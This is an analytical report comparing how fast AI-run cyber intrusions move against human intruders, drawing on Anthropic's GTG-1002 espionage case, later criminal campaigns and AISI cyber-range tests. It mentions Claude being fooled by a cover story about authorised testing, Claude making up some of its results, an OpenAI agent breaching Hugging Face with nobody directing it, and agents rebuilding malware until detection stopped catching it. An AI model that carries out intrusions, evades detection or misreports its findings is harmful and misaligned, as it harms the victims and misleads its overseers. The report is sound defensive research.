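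Parts of the 2025 report make poor advertising, since they told Anthropic's customers that spies had fooled Claude with a cover story, and that Claude had broken into real organisations and made up some of its results. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, said of the September 2026 report that the public knew about the misuse only because Anthropic had investigated it. He warned that companies would stop sharing such findings unless somebody gave them incentives or required them to. A requirement could also set minimum contents, such as indicators and a timeline, which would address many of the objections to the 2025 report.

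### Who was behind it

The Star noted that the November 2025 report did not explain how Anthropic had identified the group. Most of the public evidence came later, from Klein and Graham. Klein cited overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and targets that matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He added that he couldn't reveal everything. Graham cited technical evidence from the private network that hid the operators, along with their targets and working habits.

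The network evidence is probably the strongest, but outsiders can't examine it, and hackers can share or rent infrastructure. The targets are weaker evidence, because many governments would like to read the files of technology companies, banks and foreign ministries. The office hours fit China, but they also fit Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and Western Australia, which keep the same time.

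It is also easier to show that operators are Chinese than that a state sponsors them. In September 2026, Anthropic described a sustained espionage campaign by Chinese-speaking operators, two of whom it identified as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. They ran swarms of agents, kept records between sessions and targeted about fifty organisations. The same report says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, which makes GTG-1002's high level of organisation weaker evidence that a state was behind it.

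Anthropic has also varied in how certain it sounds about who ran the campaign. The full report stated as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group had conducted the operation, while its web summary called this an assessment made "with high confidence". In December, Graham again expressed high confidence. The September 2026 report calls it a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", though this may only be the company's current house style.

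China's response did not address any detail of the report. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the full exchange. A Bloomberg reporter asked about the allegation, wrongly describing the campaign as one against Anthropic itself. Lin called the accusation groundless, said that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law, and rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". The Star reported in its headline that China "refuted" the claim, but Lin only denied it. He would probably have given much the same answer whether or not the claim was true.

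Several experts found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American service whose owner monitors it. A well-known security researcher who goes by The Grugq asked why, if China was doing so well in AI, its hackers had to use Anthropic. Saade, the Cisco researcher who thought the hackers wanted to be seen, suggested that they might have been showing Washington what they could do. Graham thought they just wanted Claude's advanced coding and agentic abilities.

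Later events support Graham's explanation. The Russian-speaking spies in the September 2026 report also used Claude, even though the GTG-1002 case had already shown that Anthropic might catch them and publish the details. They had no obvious wish to be seen. State-linked groups apparently accept that risk for a better tool, so the choice of Claude is weak evidence against the attribution.

Most of the speed claims would hold even if the attribution is wrong. The request rate, Claude's hours, the operators' minutes and the number of decisions describe activity in Anthropic's logs, and neither they nor the time to detection depend on who the operators were. The attribution does affect estimates of who else could work at this pace. Anthropic described the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated. If a state paid for the framework and the hidden network, few others might have been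 able to copy the operation in 2025, but if a handful of students or criminals built them, many more people could already work at the same pace.

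## How the pace compares with human intruders and controlled tests

Some human intruders have begun stealing data within minutes of getting into a network, which is probably faster than Claude was in either of Anthropic's timed examples. GTG-1002's pace stands out more in terms of how many targets one operator could handle. Anthropic gave no human times for comparison, but security companies publish times for other intrusions, and several research groups have timed AI agents in controlled tests.

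### How fast human intruders move

Security companies use three main measures of an intrusion's speed, all starting when the intruder first gets into a network. Breakout time runs until the intruder moves to a second system. Time to data theft runs until data leaves the network. Dwell time runs until somebody detects the intruder, so it depends on the defenders as much as on the attacker.

CrowdStrike (2026) reported an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with the fastest at 27 seconds. It described the average as 65 percent faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attackers began taking data within four minutes, according to SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026). The breakout figures cover crime rather than espionage, and they exclude intruders who never reached a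 second system.

Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) puts the time to data theft at 72 minutes "in the fastest cases". These are the fastest quarter of intrusions, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), which gives the figure for a year earlier as 285 minutes. The data come from more than 750 major incidents that Unit 42, the company's investigation team, handled in over 50 countries between October 2024 and September 2025.

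Dwell times are far longer. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before, and 122 days for espionage. These figures come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Google Cloud attributes the rise largely to long-term espionage and to North Korean operatives working in companies' IT jobs. Long dwell times don't necessarily mean that spies work slowly, because they often aim to stay in a network.

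Mandiant found that the median time between one group's first access and its hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that this division of labour appeared in only 9 percent of the 2025 investigations. The time fell mostly because of preparation and didn't require faster hacking. The first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the initial infection, so nobody has to wait for a sale or send over a password.

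All three companies sell security products or services, and reports of alarmingly fast attacks help sales. Palo Alto Networks follows its findings with advice to use AI to contain threats "at machine speed". Mandiant and Unit 42 also mostly see intrusions serious enough for a victim to call in investigators, so their samples leave out attacks that failed early or went unnoticed.

These figures also don't give a purely human baseline, because some of the intruders used AI. Palo Alto Networks presents the fall to 72 minutes as a sign that AI is speeding up attacks. Kutscher is more cautious, writing that AI was not yet directly causing breaches in 2025 and that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. Identity weaknesses, such as stolen logins, may also partly explain the fall. They played a material role in nearly 90 percent of Palo Alto Networks' investigations,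 and an intruder with a valid account can often reach valuable data without breaking into anything else.

### Where the clocks start and stop

Anthropic's two examples use different starting and finishing points from the security companies' measures.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time, criminal intrusions | First access | Move to a second system | 29 minutes on average |
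| Time to data theft, fastest quarter | First access | Data leaves the network | 72 minutes |
| Dwell time, espionage | First access | Somebody detects the intruder | 122 days (median) |
| GTG-1002, first example | First scan | Foothold in the network | 1–4 hours, plus 2–10 minutes of review |
| GTG-1002, second example | Login with stolen credentials | Operator approves the data to take | 2–6 hours, plus 5–20 minutes of review |

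The first example ends roughly where the security companies start timing. Claude spent one to four hours finding a way in, which none of the three measures includes, so it makes no sense to call that slower than a 29-minute breakout.

Anthropic published no breakout time for GTG-1002. It would probably have included a wait for human approval, because the operators had to authorise the use of stolen credentials before Claude went deeper into a network. If an operator took half an hour to respond, that delay alone would have made the intrusion slower than CrowdStrike's average breakout time.

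The second example is more comparable to time to data theft. Even its shortest time, two hours, is longer than 72 minutes, and that excludes the earlier work of collecting the credentials. But the two hours include sorting the data and writing a summary, which Claude did after downloading the results, so some data may have left the network much sooner. A criminal who wants to extort a company can also copy files in bulk and read them later, whereas GTG-1002 had Claude pick out the valuable data.

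Dwell time is the hardest measure to compare. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, in line with Mandiant's overall median of 14 days. But Anthropic was monitoring its own service, and a victim might have found the intruders sooner or much later.

A faster break-in may shorten an espionage operation very little. Suppose a human team takes a week to get into a ministry's network and then stays there for 122 days. An AI that got in within four hours and stayed as long would cut the total from 129 days to just over 122, or by about 5 percent. The spies would get their first documents nearly a week earlier, which could matter during a negotiation or a crisis.

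### Targets per operator

A crew that takes data 72 minutes after getting in, let alone four minutes, is probably faster than Claude was in the second example, even though the times are measured differently. But the crew presumably works throughout, whereas the two timed gates required only 7 to 30 minutes of an operator's attention per target.

One person working through networks one at a time, at 72 minutes each, would finish seven in a nine-hour day. An operator who only reviewed results could in principle handle 18 to 77 in the same day if enough agents were running. Even if each intrusion took several times as long, the operator would still get through more networks than the person working alone.

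Neither figure is a realistic daily total, because the 72 minutes excludes the time needed to break into a network and the gate times exclude the operators' other reviews and checks. GTG-1002 attacked only about thirty organisations in the whole campaign, so it never came close to 77 a day. But the comparison shows how a group could be slower than a good criminal crew on any one network and still do far more work per person.

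Attacking many organisations is not new. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, mentions a criminal group called Akira that has hit more than 250. GTG-1002's thirty targets would be remarkable only if very few people were involved, and Anthropic has not disclosed how many operators the group had. CSIS argues that AI has so far affected cybercrime mainly by reducing the operator time needed for familiar attacks, which it calls "a change in timelines, not in type". That description fits GTG-1002 quite well, although CSIS treats the campaign as an early and unusual case.

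### Simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges, in which an agent must carry out a long attack by itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results from its hardest range so far.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches individual computers for attacks. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login to its systems, and must gain administrative control of the research section (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI did not plant a route for the agent to find.

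The institute tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast. Both models cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra's shorter runs cost less.

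GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) uses that run, but the median run took almost three times as long. CrowdStrike's 27 seconds is also a fastest time, so it calls for the same caution.

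Zorz does not say how long a human would take on Zero Energy. According to NIST, the US standards agency, an older AISI range called The Last Ones is a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Zero Energy has stronger defences, so an expert would probably need longer. If so, GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run was faster than a person's, though perhaps not by a large factor. This is only a guess based on a different network.

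Results on The Last Ones mostly concern success rather than speed. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The Mythos version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens rather than by time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, or about 4.7 million an hour. At that pace, 100 million tokens would last about 21 hours, but models run at different speeds, so a token limit is only a rough guide to elapsed time.

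In April 2026, seven months after Anthropic detected GTG-1002, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. The Claude models available in 2025 would therefore probably have failed to complete the attack on this weakly defended network by themselves. GTG-1002's few successful intrusions may have needed fewer steps than the test, or the operators' framework and checks may have made up for what Claude couldn't do alone.

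AISI also estimates models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI estimated a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80 percent reliability for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released about two weeks after detecting the campaign. The model might take two minutes or an hour to finish a task that takes an expert 16 minutes, so the estimate doesn't measure the model's speed.

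By that estimate, a model of that generation was fairly reliable on short tasks, which is one reason for GTG-1002's framework to split the work into small ones. But even with an 80 percent chance of success on each task, a chain of ten independent tasks with no retries would succeed only about 11 percent of the time ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$). An attacker therefore needs retries and checks, which add time beyond that of the individual tasks. AISI set a low token limit for these estimates, so they understate what the models could do with more tokens.

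### AI agents against professionals

Lin and colleagues' test on a university network allows a more direct comparison with people. In the ten hours that counted, the better version of ARTEMIS found nine valid vulnerabilities and the other found six. The ten professionals averaged about seven, and the two most productive found 13 each. ARTEMIS came second in the overall ranking, but Lin and colleagues scored severity and technical difficulty, not speed.

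The professionals had access for four days and could spread up to ten hours of active work over them, for instance by starting a long scan and coming back for the results. ARTEMIS worked without breaks, so its findings might have been ready by the evening, and a professional's several days later, even if both had worked for ten hours. The top-ranked professional also had a head start, having done a significant amount of reconnaissance before receiving the test machine.

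An hourly rate can be misleading when an agent stops early. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes, after four valid findings. That is at least 12 an hour, about nine times the pace of the most productive professionals, but its total was still only four. ARTEMIS ran much longer, and its peak of eight sub-agents was almost three times its average of 2.82. If GTG-1002's activity was similarly uneven, its usual request rate would have been well below the peak that Anthropic reported.

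An AI system competed more directly against human teams in October 2025, a month after Anthropic detected the campaign. In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe how their system, CAI, took part in a 48-hour contest run by Dragos, an industrial security company. More than 1,000 teams worked on 34 challenges about industrial control systems. CAI used a model called alias1, with occasional help from other models.

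CAI reached 10,000 points first, in 5.42 hours. The fastest human team took 5.59 hours, about ten minutes longer. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasise that CAI scored 37 percent more points per hour, but they compare it with the average of the five teams that finished highest, one of which took more than 20 hours to reach 10,000 points. CAI was 3 percent faster than the fastest human team.

After three hours, CAI had 3,300 points, while the leading human teams had between 6,300 and 7,900. CAI took the lead around the seventh hour, scored its last points at 20.3 hours and finished sixth with 32 challenges solved. Its developers stopped it after 24 hours, so the contest doesn't show whether it could have kept up for the full two days.

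The comparison favours CAI in some ways. The published scores leave out the penalties for using hints, and CAI used every hint available. People also fetched the challenges for CAI, submitted its answers and gave it some guidance. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, and chose which measures to emphasise.

In one challenge, CAI found the answer, hidden in a suspicious program, within about 90 seconds. The contest server recorded the submission 6 minutes 38 seconds after the start, because the agent kept checking and a person had to hand in the answer. Such delays add up over 32 challenges, and the researchers blame manual steps for CAI's slow first hour.

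Most of the contest involved analysing files and recorded network traffic, not breaking into live systems. It is therefore better evidence of how quickly an agent can interpret technical material than of how quickly it can carry out an intrusion, although GTG-1002 had to do both.

### What the tests leave out

The most important omission from the controlled tests is active defenders. AISI acknowledged that its earlier ranges had neither defenders nor defensive tools, and did not penalize agents for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automatic protection on individual computers, but no security team investigated or responded. In Lin and colleagues' study, the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked.

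An agent can scan quickly and noisily when nobody will remove it from the network. The tests probably overstate how fast it would be against an alert security team, because it would have to slow down or risk losing its access. Models also seem to have improved less at avoiding detection than at attacking. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all its network attack simulations, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, the two models scored 52 and 51 percent respectively. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on what it called fully hardened targets, even though GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, so the two organisations evidently mean different things by "hardened".

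The defenders of many real networks, however, respond slowly. Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days is more than twenty times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Defenders would probably notice an unrestrained agent sooner than the intruders in Mandiant's sample, who may have been quieter. But they would have to notice it much sooner to interrupt a 15-hour attack. A test range without a security team may be fairly realistic for an organisation that checks its alerts once a week.

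Several features of Zero Energy made the attack easier. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, so some of the recorded times may leave out a stage AISI intended to include. AISI also turned off a built-in Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation, and used software without the latest security updates. The models' own cyber safeguards were off, so these times don't measure how fast a customer could attack a network with the public versions.

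Other features may have slowed the models down. The simulated company had no real users and none of the forgotten systems that accumulate in real organisations, and both give intruders easier ways in. Stolen logins and similar weaknesses are common in real breaches, so an agent could sometimes reach its goal faster in an ordinary company than in AISI's small simulated one. Zorz notes AISI's view that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could also improve the results.

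The tests also simplify the goal. In Zero Energy, the agent knew what it had to obtain and could tell when it had succeeded. A spy also has to decide which documents are valuable. Test times therefore probably understate how long an intruder needs to get a useful result.

AISI's agents never had to stop for a person, so waiting for approval would lengthen the times further. If operators who kept GTG-1002's office hours started a 15.4-hour run at 09:00, it would finish at about 00:24, and they would see the result at 09:00 the next day, 24 hours after the start. A run as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's best would finish by 14:18, leaving time to start on another target the same working day.

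## How fast other AI-run intrusions moved

Several other AI-run intrusions were as fast as GTG-1002's intrusions, or faster. In one, about ten weeks after Anthropic detected GTG-1002, an intruder who was probably using AI took control of a cloud account in eight minutes. The published times start and stop at different points, and the companies that publish them tend to pick striking cases.

### The extortion case of summer 2025

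In August 2025, three months before it disclosed GTG-1002, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. It said the attacks had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The number of actual breaches may be lower.

Anthropic gave no times for individual intrusions. The extortionist targeted seventeen organisations in a month, or about one every two days. GTG-1002 targeted about thirty in perhaps 24 days, roughly twice that pace. But the extortionist may have broken into more organisations than GTG-1002 did, since Anthropic confirmed only a handful of GTG-1002's intrusions. The Hacker News (2025) dated the extortionist's thefts to July 2025. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 dated the extortion case to June, but July fits better with an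 August report about "just the last month".

A criminal directed the operation throughout but left Claude a good deal of discretion, and Anthropic wrote that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions". The criminal gave Claude a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing, much like the one GTG-1002 used. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access points, helped with live break-ins, sorted the stolen data and worked out how much to demand from each victim. GTG-1002's operators went further by building an attack framework around Claude.

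The ransom notes demanded $75,000 to $500,000 and gave victims 48 to 72 hours to pay. An extortionist's goal is payment, so even after an instant break-in, the attacker could have waited two or three days to achieve it.

### Times for single intrusions

Three intrusions ended at nearly the same point, with full control of a victim's cloud environment, but took very different times.

The first is in Anthropic's September 2026 report and involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. Anthropic found that they went from a single stolen developer token, a code that gives access to a developer's account, to full administrative control in roughly three hours. That doesn't include the time they took to obtain the token or copy the victim's internal data. In intrusions of this kind, people typically set a general goal, such as getting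 what they could from a stolen login, and decided how to make money from the result. The AI studied the victim's systems, then wrote and ran scripts until the task was complete. Anthropic didn't say how much time people spent on their part.

The three-hour figure also excludes the time spent searching for logins to steal. One affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and tokens that developers had left inside.

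The cloud security company Sysdig reported an attack on 28 November 2025 in which an intruder stole login details left in public storage and gained administrator access eight minutes later (Brucato and Clark, 2026, *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*). Brucato and Clark inferred the use of AI from traces such as a link to an Anthropic code repository that doesn't exist. The intruder also tried account numbers that didn't belong to the victim, two of which were digits in ascending or descending order. Such mistakes delay an automated intruder only slightly, because the cloud service refuses the request. The traces don't show how much a person directed the attack.

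Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes the slowest of the three intrusions. Attackers used language models to automate part of the work and got from a developer's computer to full control of the cloud environment in less than 72 hours.

All three intruders seem to have used AI, so its use alone can't explain why one needed minutes and another up to three days. The access each started with probably mattered more. The intruder who took eight minutes had a stolen account that could already read much of the victim's environment and change a program that ran with administrator rights.

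Sysdig also published the most detailed timeline of an AI-run intrusion, *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026). It describes an attack on 10 May 2026 in which an agent reached an internal database through a vulnerable server, a cloud account and a second server. Clark puts the attack at under an hour, but the times in the article run from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23, almost 69 minutes. The intruder spent about 15 minutes on the first server, and nothing happened for the next 48 minutes. The intruder then took four minutes to find a key in the cloud account and log in to the second server, and less than two minutes to copy the database.

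Clark thinks the attacker spent the pause moving the stolen credentials from one set of tools to another, but gives its length as four minutes in the text and 48 in the timeline. If the longer figure is right, the pause took up 70 percent of the time, and an agent twice as fast would have cut the total only from 69 minutes to 58. It is unknown whether a person caused the delay, but it slowed the intrusion just as a result waiting for GTG-1002's operators would slow that campaign.

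The agent's fastest recorded burst was 12 requests in 22 seconds, about one every two seconds, which is slower than GTG-1002's reported peak. It still got the database quickly because it found a working key and password. Clark doesn't say who owned the systems. Security companies often put decoys online to record attackers, and if these systems were decoys, nobody was trying to stop the agent and the data was worthless.

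Clark is more careful than Anthropic about what speed proves, noting that ordinary scripts can also be fast and work in parallel. The argument for an AI agent is based instead on the intruder's behavior. The intruder left a planning note in Chinese among its commands, picked passwords out of earlier results and used them in the next step, and guessed at the contents of a database it had never seen. Anthropic described this kind of evidence for GTG-1002 but didn't publish it in detail.

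*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, describes a ransomware attack in which the attacker went from breaking in through a public interface to using the victim's own AI services in less than ten hours. A person set the objectives and made the important decisions, while agents mapped the network, searched code for passwords and took over the system that stored the company's secrets. The agents also wrote an 80-page audit of the victim's security. They tried to plant hidden access in the company's infrastructure code, but its rules for approving changes blocked them.

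Unit 42 estimated that human teams would have needed around two weeks. That is 34 times as long as the attack took if the teams worked around the clock, but only eight times as long if they worked ten eight-hour days. The estimate also assumes several teams working together, so the saving in labour could be larger than either figure. Some of the evidence that AI was used came from the attacker, who boasted of it during ransom negotiations and had a reason to seem formidable. But Unit 42 also found files that agents had used to pass information to one another, as well as calls to several AI models.

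| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brucato and Clark | Theft of login details | Administrator access | 8 minutes |
| Clark | First connection to a vulnerable server | Database copied | 69 minutes |
| Anthropic, ShinyHunters | Stolen developer token in hand | Full control of the cloud environment | About 3 hours |
| Unit 42 | Break-in through a public interface | Use of the victim's AI services | Under 10 hours |
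| Google Cloud | Developer's computer | Full control of the cloud environment | Under 72 hours |

Claude worked for a total of three to ten hours in GTG-1002's two timed examples, not counting the stage between them. That is similar to Unit 42's case and slower than the first two cases in the table. But GTG-1002's first example includes one to four hours spent finding a way in, which an intruder with a stolen login can skip.

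### Many targets at once

For the other timed cases, Anthropic's September 2026 report gives the amount of work an operation completed in a given period, and that amount depends heavily on what one counts.

One ShinyHunters affiliate collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, or about one set a minute. AI agents did nearly all of the work. The affiliate had already breached a software provider that held data for roughly 200 customers, and it took the tokens from a store of login sessions. The 34 hours appear to cover only the collection, not the earlier breach. Anthropic didn't list the human decisions in this case or say how many of the tokens worked.

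A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. GTG-1002 took perhaps two weeks or more to attack a similar number of targets, so the criminal was at least three times as fast. The criminal had found one method that worked and repeated it with small changes, which is much easier than working out how to break into thirty different kinds of organisation. A person defined the scope of each attack. Agents then surveyed the targets and tried to break in, working in parallel and retesting their findings before reporting them.

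The four-day figure covers attempts on thirty companies, and Anthropic did not report how many of them the attacker breached. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed.

The hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys was a single French speaker. This person tracked 42 targets, including European political parties, media outlets and think-tanks, and gained internal access to at least 14. Sub-agents surveyed the targets, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models, while the hacktivist chose the targets and published the stolen data. If all 14 intrusions happened within the month, the pace was about one every two days, almost the same as that of the 2025 extortionist. The hacktivist breached at least a third of the targets, well above GTG-1002's rate of about 13 percent, though GTG-1002's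 targets were probably harder to breach.

The largest count comes from Amazon, for a campaign in which AI had the least independence. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that got into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, or about 15 a day. The attackers used AI to plan attacks and write tools, but the high count came from automated scanning for devices with weak passwords and exposed login pages. When they met patched systems or closed connections, they usually failed and moved on. Several of the devices could belong to one organisation, so the figure isn't a count of victims.

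Google investigated a case in which AI agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and then set up the agents, which scanned for credentials and fixed their own technical problems without a human operator. If the six hours are counted from when the agents started, they exclude the time taken by the initial break-in.

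### Attacks without approval gates

*Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (eSecurity Planet) reports that, as of September 2026, Google had not yet seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. Google reported one two months later. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watches for security fixes in widely used software, works out what flaw each fix repairs, writes an attack and carries it out. It targeted French websites in media, entertainment and education. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim of a first in 2025, because people still approved some steps in the GTG-1002 campaign.

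Removing the approval gates avoids a wait that could have delayed GTG-1002 by almost 63 hours over a weekend, but no time has been published for any single intrusion in Google's case. The relevant measure for such a system would be the time between a software company releasing a fix and the attack working. According to Otto, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, but most of them didn't work and were probably written by AI. The attack tools also left a lot of traces, so the attackers gave up stealth for speed.

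Claims that an attack ran "without a human" can also mean different things. Sysdig said a June 2026 attack by an intruder it tracks as JadePuffer was the first in which an agent managed a ransomware extortion from surveying the victim to delivering the ransom note. But CyberScoop points out that the agent didn't perform every step. The configuration file for Google's system contained instructions for the user, so somebody had to set up that system too.

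In July 2026, an OpenAI agent that no criminal directed broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This may be the best-documented autonomous intrusion. Otto reports that the agent did not appear to be aimed at specific targets. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to Elastic, a company that sells security software, and published a technical timeline 11 days after disclosing the breach. No victim of GTG-1002 has published anything similar.

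### Ready-made attack frameworks

GTG-1002's operators had to build their framework, but later attackers could download one. The Russian-speaking criminal and the French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's report both used public frameworks such as PentAGI. Google saw PentAGI and a similar program called CAIRN used against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. On 30 October 2026, Google published *ARTEX and Friends*, a guide to defending against "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use another such framework.

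Attackers used CyberStrikeAI, a framework with 44 agents, against targets in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). If all 44 ran at once and each made one request every ten seconds, they would make 4.4 requests a second, about the same as GTG-1002's peak. Some of the agents may be specialists that seldom run together, so the usual rate could be much lower. Still, attackers may now need little more than an existing program and money for model fees to reach a request rate that Anthropic called impossible for people in 2025.

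Ready-made software shortens the preparation for an intrusion, which published intrusion times don't include. Building a framework from scratch has also become easier. The attacker in Google's credential case built one from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions.

Some attackers have also removed the human approval step between finding a weakness and exploiting it. The criminal who attacked the AI companies ran an open-source framework that did both in the same run, without supervision. Such a run can continue overnight, whereas GTG-1002's attacks had to wait until an operator was there to approve the exploitation.

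These frameworks don't make every attacker equally capable. The group Amazon investigated couldn't adapt when conditions differed from the AI's plan, even though the plan was technically accurate. But Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people using AI used about 16 different attack techniques on average, only slightly fewer than the most skilled, who used about 20. These counts don't show whether the techniques worked or how long they took.

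### How typical the fast cases are

Anthropic wrote that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it had chosen the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts gives a better idea of ordinary misuse. Only 54 of the accounts, or 6.5 percent, used AI for lateral movement, while 560 used it to develop malware. Most of these people were using Claude to prepare for attacks, so the time an AI takes inside a victim's network wasn't relevant to what they did.

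The true share may be even lower. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably left out many that Anthropic banned before they had done much. They also treated each account as one actor, although GTG-1002 alone used many accounts. But the study ended in March 2026, before most of the timed cases, and the use of AI was already shifting towards work inside compromised networks. Its use to find valid accounts there rose by 8.9 percent between the two halves of the study.

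The online database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 reported attacks by 17 November 2026. AI ran 25 of them on its own and 67 semi-autonomously, together 32 percent, and assisted a person in the other 197. The share of autonomous and semi-autonomous attacks rose from 13 of 80 incidents in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026, though some of that rise may reflect greater interest from security companies and journalists. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 incidents.

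The two sources count different things, but the gap between 6.5 and 32 percent is consistent with dramatic cases being more likely to be published. The same bias probably affects the reported times, since an eight-minute takeover attracts attention and an agent that spends three days failing to enter a network may never be reported. A fair comparison with the 29-minute average breakout time of criminal intruders would require a median time for AI-run intrusions, which none of these companies published.

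Government figures could eventually reduce the reliance on security companies for information about these attacks. Switzerland has confirmed its first five cyberattacks using AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. Five cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and failed attacks are harder to notice, but AI and security companies are no longer the only sources of evidence for successful attacks of this kind.

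### Autonomy and harm

An attack can be fast or autonomous without being harmful. Anthropic called autonomy and harm "separate axes" and said people had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises in its September report. It didn't list those compromises, but its account of the Russian espionage group shows how much damage a closely directed attack can do. A person made each targeting decision, while Claude ran commands and extracted data. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, along with registry data on over half a million companies.

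The criminal who attacked thirty AI companies in four days never got the model he or she wanted. The eight-minute intruder collected the victim's internal data and secrets. The intruder also rented a powerful computer at the victim's expense but shut it down after five minutes, and Brucato and Clark couldn't determine why.

The Russian group automated much of its operation, including the repair of its own tools. When a security product detected its malware, agents changed and rebuilt the program until the product no longer recognised it. Anthropic thinks this could, in theory, let attackers recover faster than defenders can update their detection, though it did not say how long the rebuilding took. For spies who plan to stay for months, recovering quickly after detection could matter more than breaking in faster.

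Autonomy can still increase the total harm. Anthropic argues that it reduces the skill and labour each campaign needs while leaving the possible gains about the same, so targets that once weren't worth the effort become attractive. If Unit 42's estimate is roughly right, a company too small to justify two weeks of work by a team of intruders could be worth ten hours of an agent's time.
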